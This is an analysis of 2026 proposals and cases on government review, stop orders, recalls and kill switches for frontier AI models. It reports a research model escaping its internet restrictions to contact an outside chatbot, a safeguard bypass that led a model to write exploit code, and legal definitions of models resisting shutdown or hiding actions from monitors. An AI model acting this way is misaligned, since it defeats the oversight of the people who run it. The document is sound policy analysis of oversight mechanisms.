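The administration says the review is voluntary. In the order's opening section, Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (reprinted in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, 2026). When the White House announced its accord with the companies on 29 September, the vice president likewise praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

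The administration is right about the law. An executive order can't create a licensing system without powers that Congress has already granted, and this one explicitly disclaims any intention to create one. Ball's argument is about what happens to a company that refuses. De Mooy thinks the developers probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Anthropic's models had just been offline for 19 days under an export-control order, so OpenAI had a recent example of how the government could use other powers against a company.

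The GPT-5.6 case alone can't show whether review amounts to unofficial licensing, because a company would delay the release whether it was agreeing to a friendly request or giving in to a threat. Ball's prediction that officials would keep refusing until they had a standard looks too strong, since the restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted only two weeks and the framework wasn't due until August. But the quick approval doesn't show that OpenAI could have gone ahead without it in practice. The stronger evidence for unofficial licensing is that OpenAI held back a finished product, at real cost, even though the scheme left it legally free to release it.

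### The position in December 2026

Six months after the order, the review still has no published criteria. On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's approval rule would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. This was a passing remark with no new cases, so it is better evidence of how informed observers see the system than of how often officials have refused a release.

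MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump still favours voluntary commitments and has called the September accord "morally binding". Schiff replied in October that moral authority would not be enough, because a company that slows down for safety risks falling behind one that doesn't. Reuters reported that, besides hiring auditors and setting internal controls, the companies will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance with the accord by 31 January. A company would learn more about its own conduct from these steps, but not what a model has to do to pass the government's review.

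Companies that dislike licensing might therefore prefer the MONITOR Act to the present arrangement, if it gave them written criteria and a way to challenge a refusal. Ball compares them to the cryptocurrency industry, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable pressure from officials.

The new Congress will be friendlier to such a law. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. But if Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

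## The grounds and procedure for ordering a company to stop

Most of the plans, unlike the MONITOR Act's licensing system, would let a company go ahead unless the government ordered it to stop. How effective this power is depends on what officials must prove and whether they must convince a judge before the order takes effect or only defend it afterwards.

### Anthropic's June menu

In its June framework, Anthropic firmly recommends some enforcement powers, such as penalties for companies that skip required evaluations. A government could adopt all of these recommended powers and still be unable to stop a model. Anthropic writes that there should ultimately be some way to block or deter dangerous deployments, but it offers only "possible approaches", with remedies and safeguards that lawmakers can mix and match. Lawmakers could also begin with a "lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice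 as AI becomes more capable and outside evaluation matures. Press summaries that call the plan an "FAA for AI", after the agency that certifies aircraft, often miss that the power to block a model is only an option in it.

Under the approach Anthropic describes in most detail, a government agency would read a company's system cards, risk reports and outside evaluations, and look for any of four violations:

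- The company has not completed and published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The company or the evaluator found that the company's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

A company could therefore face a ban over a missing document or a rushed review, even if nobody had shown its models to be dangerous. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise avoid a bad finding by preventing anyone from making one.

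The agency could fine the company for deploying models with inadequately controlled risks, or ban it from deploying further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could make the company restrict access to a model already in use. The ban on further models would work mainly as leverage. If an evaluator found a significant risk in Heron, the agency could block Heron's successor while Heron stayed on the market. The company would have a strong reason to fix Heron quickly, but the risk would remain until it did.

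Anthropic then lists three safeguards against an overbearing agency. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one. If a catastrophe were imminent, they could expedite the lawsuit or allow a provisional remedy that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could also forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk.

The remaining safeguard is that the agency would have to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standard and ignore anything unrelated to their evaluations or dangerous abilities. A developer could also challenge a remedy in court on an expedited schedule. The equal-treatment rule would help a company that had fallen out with the government if a rival had a similar model on sale. It would help less with the most capable model on the market, because there would be no equivalent model to compare it with.

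If the plan had no safeguards, officials who thought Heron too dangerous could ban its successor on their own authority. Adding all the safeguards would mean that officials could not act on the danger until the company or its evaluator had declared it significant, and they would then have to persuade a judge.

### The October draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. According to Baker Botts, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

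Only the Commerce Department could then act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the draft bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case in court, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

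Judges reviewing an agency's technical decision usually ask whether it was reasonable. Under this draft, a judge would instead have to decide whether Heron could help someone make a pathogen. Heron's maker employs some of the world's leading experts on that question. And because Commerce is asking for the order, the company might only need to leave the judge unsure to defeat it.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not stop a model that might kill only a few people, or one that enabled large-scale fraud. The complaint about the numerical thresholds also applies to California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, which use the same ones. But in SB 53 the thresholds help define which risks a company has to assess and disclose. Using them as the minimum for a stop order restricts the government far more,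 because it could not halt a danger that fell below them, however certain that danger was.

### What narrowed between June and October

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic’s Advanced AI Framework", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, later said it translated the framework's ideas into legislative language but did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces part of his statement.

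This is a fair description of some of the draft. The June options included going through a court and, in effect, the casualty and damage figures, because Anthropic had recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. But the grounds for an order became narrower. In June, a "significant" risk was enough for a remedy and an imminent one justified acting faster, while in October any order required an imminent risk.

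The October draft also drops procedural failures as grounds for blocking anything. Under the June approach, a company that skipped its outside evaluation could have faced a ban on new models. Automated AI research, one of the four risk categories in June, is not among the three causes that justify an order, although Hashim says the draft has useful provisions on that risk elsewhere. Commerce would have to go to a judge every time, so it could no longer impose a provisional remedy itself while a court considered the case.

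The October draft gives officials more room in one respect. Commerce would make its own case about the danger, which the strictest version of the June plan would have forbidden. How much this helps depends on whether Commerce has staff who can out-argue a frontier AI company before a judge who does not have to defer to them.

The draft drew a hostile response, and Anthropic promised within days to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino's firmest commitments were about state law. On blocking, he said the aim was to let Commerce ask a court, with the support of an evaluator's assessment, to stop a model that has dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That aim is closer to the June framework than to the draft, since a model can meet both conditions when no catastrophe is near.

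Amodei's outline of 30 November went further in the same direction. According to Common Dreams, it would let the government block models deemed unsafe after independent testing. A reference to "Anthropic's position" on stopping a model is therefore ambiguous without a date.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop before a court reviews the order. Trahan's revised version keeps a blocking power, but the procedure described here comes from the House of Representatives' July text and may change as she rewrites the bill.

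The Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The list of causes is longer than Anthropic's and includes help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A model that, on its own, defrauded people of more than $1 billion in a single incident could qualify, though apparently not under Anthropic's draft. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by renaming the model.

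The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. The company would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to rule on it. At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

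A provisional order would last at most 45 days. Before it lapsed, the Secretary could replace it with a final order, which would require a written finding, last 90 days and be renewable on a new finding. The company could not go to the federal district court in Washington until the final order was issued, unless it had a constitutional claim. The judge could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case.

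An unscrupulous Secretary could exploit this by issuing a provisional order and never following it with a final one. The Secretary would then not have to defend the order in court, except against constitutional claims. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, although Congress would receive a copy of each within three days. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but one well-timed order could still do serious damage, because 45 days is almost a third of the 20 weeks in which the developer in the earlier example earns back much of its training cost.

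The bill also concentrates power in one official. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that office's advice. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft has a similar bar on other agencies, which its critics sometimes present as unusual. Neither bar would necessarily settle disputes over orders issued on other grounds, such as the export-control order that took Anthropic's models offline in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official who cited foreign access instead of imminent catastrophe could argue that they still had the power to issue such an order.

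The most important word in the bill may be "imminent", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now, even if the catastrophe itself is not close. A model that already has a material chance of contributing to a mass killing arguably poses a present risk, even if nobody is planning an attack. That reading would give the Secretary very broad power, but it would also make the word "imminent" almost redundant, and courts usually try to give every word in a law some effect. Fathom, which supports the bill, evidently reads it more narrowly. It wants the government to be able to make companies close safety gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

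### California's shutdown orders

The expert panel whose report Newsom released in November proposed letting California officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the power would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that go wrong. Because the shutdown would be immediate, any court challenge would come afterwards.

Allowing an order only after the company has refused to act protects developers that cooperate, and would probably prevent many mistaken orders. This condition would be less useful against a company that agreed to act and then delayed, so a law would need to set a deadline for the company's response.

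The panel also wants developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, which would show in advance whether a company could obey an order to stop. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". The panel's report only makes recommendations, so legislators would still have to write the threshold and the standard of proof into a bill.

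### A dangerous model that nobody sells

Suppose Heron's maker keeps the newest version for internal use, and about 400 employees work with it without the biology safeguards that customers' versions have. An outside evaluator finds that it could guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. Nobody appears to be planning an attack. The evaluator estimates a 1% chance that an employee or a thief will use the model for an attack in the next year, or about 0.02% in any given week, and thinks such an attack could kill 10,000 people. The risk is significant, but it isn't imminent in the ordinary sense of the word.

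If lawmakers had adopted Anthropic's June approach, the evaluator's finding would be the violation, so the agency would not have to prove the danger separately. The company would probably lose if it argued that a model it never released is not "deployed", because the framework refers elsewhere to models that a developer "deploys internally". The remedy is a harder problem, because a ban on further models would still let the 400 employees use this one, and the agency could restrict their access only by treating the case as extreme. If the agency had to sue, the case could take months, since the provisional remedies are for imminent risks. If lawmakers had chosen the lighter start, the agency might have no power to stop the model.

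Under the October draft, the evaluator would not have to warn Commerce within 72 hours, and Commerce would have no grounds to go to court. No other federal agency could intervene. The draft covers internal use and names biological weapons, so the only obstacle is timing. Commerce would have to persuade a judge that a 1% chance spread over a year counts as near-term.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company of this size would already have a licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to unredacted records at any time (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026), which makes it more likely to learn of a model that never goes on sale. If it decided that the model's expected benefits no longer outweighed its catastrophic risk, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the company, and the company would have another seven to reply with a plan. The verifier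 would have to refer the matter for an emergency order only if it judged the risk imminent, and it would then have 72 hours to do so. The Secretary could still suspend the model that day by treating the risk as "present", but would have to defend that reading in court after issuing a final order.

California's officials would first need to hear about the model. The 48-hour reporting rule covers incidents, and none has occurred. If officials found out, they could ask the company to add safeguards and consider a shutdown order if it refused. The wording of the law would determine whether a dangerous ability counts as a system going awry before anyone has misused it.

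| Plan | Who could stop the model | What they would have to prove | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June, with agency review | The agency, alone or through a court | That the evaluator found a significant risk, and that the case is extreme | At once if it can act alone; perhaps months if it has to sue |
| Anthropic, October draft | Nobody, unless a judge accepts the risk as near-term | A near-term risk above the casualty or damage threshold | Only after a judge rules |
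| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk counts as "present" | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | The same day |
| California, November | State officials, if the company refuses to act | For legislators to decide | Immediately |

All four plans could reach a model used only inside a company, but only if someone outside finds out that it is dangerous. Unlike a public release, an internal model may have no release date and no customers to notice problems. The SAFE AI Act addresses this more directly. Its embedded government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, and the Secretary of Commerce would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, according to Hashim and colleagues. Most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start, so for a while the Secretary might be able to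 halt an internal model but have no evaluators to report that it was dangerous.

### Blocking the wrong model and failing to block the right one

The argument for requiring imminence is that slower dangers leave time for gentler methods. If an attack is a year away, officials can negotiate, demand better safeguards or ask Congress for a new law. This is a good reason to limit an emergency power, but it is much weaker if officials have no other power to use. The 1% chance of 10,000 deaths in the example equals 100 expected deaths, while a model with a 50% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people next week accounts for 30. Under the October draft, Commerce could stop only the second model, and it would have no lesser order to use against the first.

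Requiring a judge's approval also takes time. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each day of leading to an attack, and the evaluator uses the full 72 hours to report it. If Commerce then needs five days to prepare its case and the judge takes two weeks, the model runs for 22 days, and the chance of an attack is about 20%. If the Secretary can order a halt the day after the warning, the model runs for four days and the chance is about 4%. Federal judges can act within hours when they have to, but requiring them to decide every technical question afresh doesn't encourage such speed.

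Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim reports his objection that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but would not be told to consider the harm from not blocking it. This may matter less than it seems, because Commerce would have to prove a grave public danger before the judge weighed these harms, and judges ordinarily consider the public interest before granting an injunction. Still, if Congress listed only the harm from blocking, the company's lawyers could argue that it had left out the other harm on purpose.

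Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces more generous comments from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank. He called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and gave Anthropic some credit for writing one, which other frontier labs had not done. He also thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. But he considered its powers to make detailed rules and order emergency shutdowns significantly weaker. He thought new bills should go further than the FRONTIER Act because political support for AI safety had grown since July.

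Bullock also gave the best defence of the weaker powers. Bullock argued that someone who took safety seriously might still limit the government's powers if they didn't trust the executive branch, because these are the provisions that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Hashim and Zvi think Anthropic's fear of the government is behind the draft. That fear is understandable after the June shutdown, and a commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong.

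But distrust of officials is a reason to check their orders, and a law can do that without delaying every order. Suppose the evaluator was mistaken about Heron, and each day offline costs its maker $50 million. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could cost the company $2.25 billion over the 45 days before it could bring an ordinary court challenge. If the order instead lapsed after seven days unless a judge confirmed it, the company could lose at most $350 million before a judge looked at the evidence. A dangerous model would still stop on the fourth day. Anthropic's June menu included a provisional remedy of this kind for imminent risks, which would have been better than the court-first procedure in the October draft.

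Courts can correct a Secretary who acts wrongly, but not one who refuses to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary only has to consider an order when a verifier refers a case. Anthropic's draft would let only Commerce take the evidence to a judge, and would also stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. If the Secretary were unconvinced, or too close to Heron's maker, an evaluator who sent a warning within 72 hours would have nowhere else in government to take it.

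## Withdrawing or restricting a model already in use

A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can shut it down within minutes of being ordered to. Once other people have copies, the developer may be unable to comply, because only those who control a copy can stop it.

### What a developer can take back

Suppose Heron's users find a way around its biology safeguards after launch. The most drastic response is to end public access. Heron's maker could instead limit the model to certain customers, such as vetted laboratories, or switch off one function, such as running code. It could also repair only the safeguards, or move customers back to an older model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company's own staff could keep using Heron under any of these measures, so stopping internal use takes a separate decision.

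The remaining options depend on who holds the model's weights, the files of numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. The last column of the table covers only the stolen copy, because the developer can still withdraw or restrict its own copy.

| Measure | Developer runs the model | Other cloud firms host it | Anyone can download it | Thieves have a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
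| End public access | Yes | Yes, if every host acts | Official downloads only | No |
| Limit users or functions | Yes | Yes, if the hosts' controls allow it | Only on hosts that cooperate | No |
| Repair the safeguards | Yes | Yes, once hosts install the repair | Users can ignore the repair | No |
| Return to an older model | Yes | Yes, if hosts still have it | Users can keep the new one | No |

Withdrawing Heron from cloud hosts depends mostly on contracts. An order addressed to Heron's maker may not bind the firms that host it, so the maker needs agreements that let it demand quick removal.

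TechCentral says that no authority anywhere can recall published weights, which is true of copies on people's own machines. But the largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use even downloadable ones through a hosting company, and a government can order the hosts in its territory to stop offering them. This would take Heron away from casual users but do little against a well-funded group with its own computers, the kind of user most likely to carry out a serious attack. Someone who steals a model's weights would be similarly hard to stop, and could also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards.

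### The European Commission's recall power

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as taking back or disabling what customers already have. If the same definitions apply to models, the maker of a downloadable model could comply with a withdrawal but not fully with a recall.

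JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the Act's rules on these models. If the office suspected that Heron could help people make a biological weapon, it would probably start by asking for documents. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. If the response were not enough, Article 92 would let the office demand access to Heron and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

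According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the company to meet its duties under the Act, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers during these talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Many cases would probably end this way, because the company can keep selling its product and the Commission gets a promise it can enforce.

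The Commission formally requests these measures, but a company that refuses one risks a fine. Before the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat this condition, so the harshest measure needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, EU law's general requirement of proportionality would limit when the Commission could use it.

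Article 93 has no emergency procedure and sets no time limits. The Commission could still act quickly because the talks are optional. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, and this year's amendments to the Act did not change its wording. After four months, it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will interpret it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

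On 12 June 2026, the US government had two of the world's most capable models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, taken offline overnight. They had launched only days before. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, sent the company an export-control directive that cited national security. The directive told it to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Ranasinghe, *Anthropic Halts Foreign Accesss To Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026).

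The directive did not cover American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). An order based on location would have been easier to follow, because a company can usually tell roughly where a customer is.

US export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which probably explains why the directive covered Anthropic's staff. The directive stretched the rules by applying them to people who send questions to a model but never receive a copy of it. TechCentral describes it as stretching rules built for physical goods, but the rules already covered software and technical know-how. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to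 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation and advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need to check users' nationality.

The stated concern was security. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable's safeguards, and the model then identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same.

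Both sides could accept these facts and still disagree about the order. Anthropic's comparison is a strong defence if the question is how much Fable adds to what attackers can already do, because they could switch to a rival model. But a safeguard that fails on an easy task might also fail on a harder one that only Fable can do. Someone needed to test the harder tasks, and CAISI, the government's own testing body, was the obvious candidate. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared, and could not even communicate with other agencies. CAISI may therefore have had little part in the decision.

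The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The suspension lasted 19 days, counting the first and last days. Anthropic complained that it had negotiated the models' return without any rules or protocol to follow. It wanted any blocking power to be part of a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

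Customers had no warning. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks now depend on models that the government can switch off without published criteria or a defined way to restore access. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that the export-control order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company they found inconvenient.

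### What published criteria and an appeal would have changed

De Mooy proposes that a developer facing a restriction should get a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard applied, with only narrow redactions for national security. The developer should also get a specified way to get the restriction lifted and an appeal to a different government authority. She notes that companies already have such rights in drug approval, aviation and export control itself.

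Published criteria would have mattered most in the argument over severity. Anthropic's evidence about rival models would have been central if the standard had been whether a model gives attackers significant new help, but almost irrelevant if it had been whether a safeguard against writing attack code had failed. Anthropic could also have tested Fable against published criteria before launch.

If officials had been required to give written reasons for suspending both models, they might have chosen a smaller remedy. They would have had to explain why repairing the safeguard, or switching off some of Fable's coding functions, was not enough. There may have been a good answer, such as evidence that the flaw was hard to repair.

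An appeal could have shortened the suspension, though it would not have prevented the first night's disruption if the order stayed in force while officials considered it. If Anthropic had been given two days to appeal and the government five days to answer, the company would have had a decision by 19 June, 11 days before the suspension ended. If the government had refused the appeal, the models would have stayed offline, but Anthropic would have learned what it still had to fix.

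These rights would have belonged to Anthropic, not to its customers. A hospital that relied on Fable might have had the best evidence of the harm the order was doing but no way to present it. A law could require officials to hear from such customers during an appeal.

A new procedure would also have to cover the government's existing export-control powers. According to TechCentral, the plan Hassabis published a month later would have tested Fable against a published protocol before release and handled later flaws through a managed repair process. But it would have left those powers in place, so officials could still have bypassed the protocol.

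### What companies stop without an order

Companies' safety frameworks focus on keeping dangerous models from being released, and they leave most of that decision to the company. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, but leadership can reject them, subject to oversight by a board committee. Anthropic originally promised to pause, but now states that it remains free to do so.

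In July 2026, OpenAI let some employees use a model trained for very long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It suspended their access and used the failures to design new tests, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). This is a case of a company withdrawing a model already in use, although the use was internal and limited, and no customers depended on it.

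In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI also kept many other jobs involving Astra, the model that might have critical cyber capabilities, paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

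Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. It pointed to its August risk report and argued that its most capable models needed no pause while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That reason looked weaker after METR's October review, which did not credit the low risk mainly to the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

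OpenAI's second pause came after a research model in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), summarising OpenAI's November account, reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. The run then continued for about two and a half hours.

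An automatic shutdown should have ended the run. When the shutdown failed, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped" among OpenAI's staff, according to a company statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI had adopted a rule for this situation a month earlier. Staff who could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false were supposed to pause the run immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If the rule covered this run, they missed the limit by about two hours.

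After a model escaped containment, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It also abandoned that model's training and planned to start again with better alignment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

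All these pauses affected training or internal use. They slowed OpenAI down, and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra for further safety work presumably lost the company some sales. None of them required OpenAI to withdraw a successful product from paying customers, so they are only weak evidence of what it would do in that situation. No regulator clearly had the power to require the pauses, either. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to released models and only "in some cases" to those the company uses internally.

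### How OpenAI halts a job in 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. The job sends this number with each request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. After someone orders a stop, the engine rejects every further request.

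After a stop, a program may keep running, but it can't get anything more from the model. This design doesn't rely on the program to shut itself down, because researchers constantly write and change their own code and could easily break a stop button inside it. If Control Room itself fails, the engine rejects all requests.

The maximum delay is 35 seconds because the engine briefly stores earlier permissions instead of rechecking each one. OpenAI is trying to reduce this to zero, but the time before anyone orders a stop matters far more. The company has put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem. If each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds and 3.6 million while someone spent half an hour checking whether an alarm was false. Control Room would have ended September's run soon after someone decided to stop it, but nobody made that decision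 for more than two hours.

OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or figures on how often it has stopped a job, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Control Room covers research, and OpenAI uses separate systems to take down the models it serves to the public.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A company could abandon a system like Control Room whenever it became inconvenient. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would legally require companies to be able to shut a model down.

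The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off particular users or all users, and shut the model down. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system trained with more than $100 million of computing power as an online service and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a model in its first year on sale, although the Secretary of Homeland Security could change the definition. A company that only published weights for others to download would apparently be exempt too, but a large cloud firm that hosted them might not be.

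The Secretary could order a company to act after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, as well as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to keep the weights and records as evidence, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had followed the order. Officials would verify its compliance.

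The sponsors' descriptions suggest a broader power than the bill grants. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill applies only after an incident has occurred. Officials could not use it against a model merely because a test showed that the model could help make a pathogen. The bill also excludes incidents in structured testing. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Hugging Face break-in didn't count because its agents were taking part in an evaluation, even though the victim was a real company. Lawmakers could fix this by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

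The bill provides a much faster review than the FRONTIER Act. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if no answer came within five days, the order would stand. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. The bill would not have applied to the Fable dispute, because getting past a safeguard in a researcher's test is not a covered incident. If it had applied, Anthropic would have had an answer by 19 June.

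Lieu has described the response as graduated, with a shutdown only as a last resort. The bill lists intermediate measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The Secretary would have to consider these, along with the risk to critical infrastructure, when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. The test for an emergency order is looser, because the order must be proportionate to the incident but the bill doesn't explicitly require weighing the harm to people who depend on the model.

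### Who bears the cost of a shutdown

Suppose 500 hospitals use Heron to check prescriptions, and in each hospital it catches one serious error a week that the staff would miss. One in a hundred of these errors would be fatal. If the government shuts Heron down for 19 days, the hospitals miss about 1,360 errors and about 14 patients die.

Suppose also that Heron's flaw creates a 1% chance per year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Over 19 days, that amounts to about five expected deaths, so the shutdown does more harm than good. But if the hospitals can switch to an older model that lacks the dangerous ability and catches 80% of the errors, about three patients die, and the recall is worthwhile. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year, the expected deaths from the flaw rise to about 52, and even a complete shutdown is justified.

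Whether a recall is worth it can therefore depend on fallbacks, which someone has to arrange before an emergency. A developer could keep its previous model ready to run, and a hospital could practise working without either model. Both precautions cost money, and the company selling Heron has little reason to remind hospitals that they may need to work without it.

An ordinary firm usually has less at stake than a hospital. A firm that uses Heron to draft contracts would lose some money and time, but 19 days offline could drive away the customers of a firm whose product is built on Heron, while the developer that caused the problem might survive easily. Even a day's notice would help such firms, but it would also give attackers time to use the flaw. A government could avoid much of this conflict by restricting the dangerous function at once and giving notice before ending the rest of the service.

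Foreign governments are in a weaker position because they may have no influence over the decision. June's directive targeted foreign nationals, and a ministry that had built a public service on Fable would have lost access to it even though no one had accused the ministry of wrongdoing. TechCentral objects that the Hassabis plan would give South Africa and other African countries no say in which models reach them.

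These governments can protect themselves by using several suppliers or running a downloadable model on their own computers. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, and the company released its latest model openly. Such a model appeals to a ministry worried about another overnight shutdown because Washington cannot switch it off. However, this also means that nobody outside the ministry can shut it down if its safeguards later fail.

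## Proposed oversight bodies and who controls them

How strictly an oversight body tests Heron, refuses it or orders it off the market will depend partly on who appoints the body's staff, who pays them and who can overrule them. OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI. Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, and Hassabis wants an industry-funded body like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Altman has also proposed an international forum led by the United States.

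| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | What it could order | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
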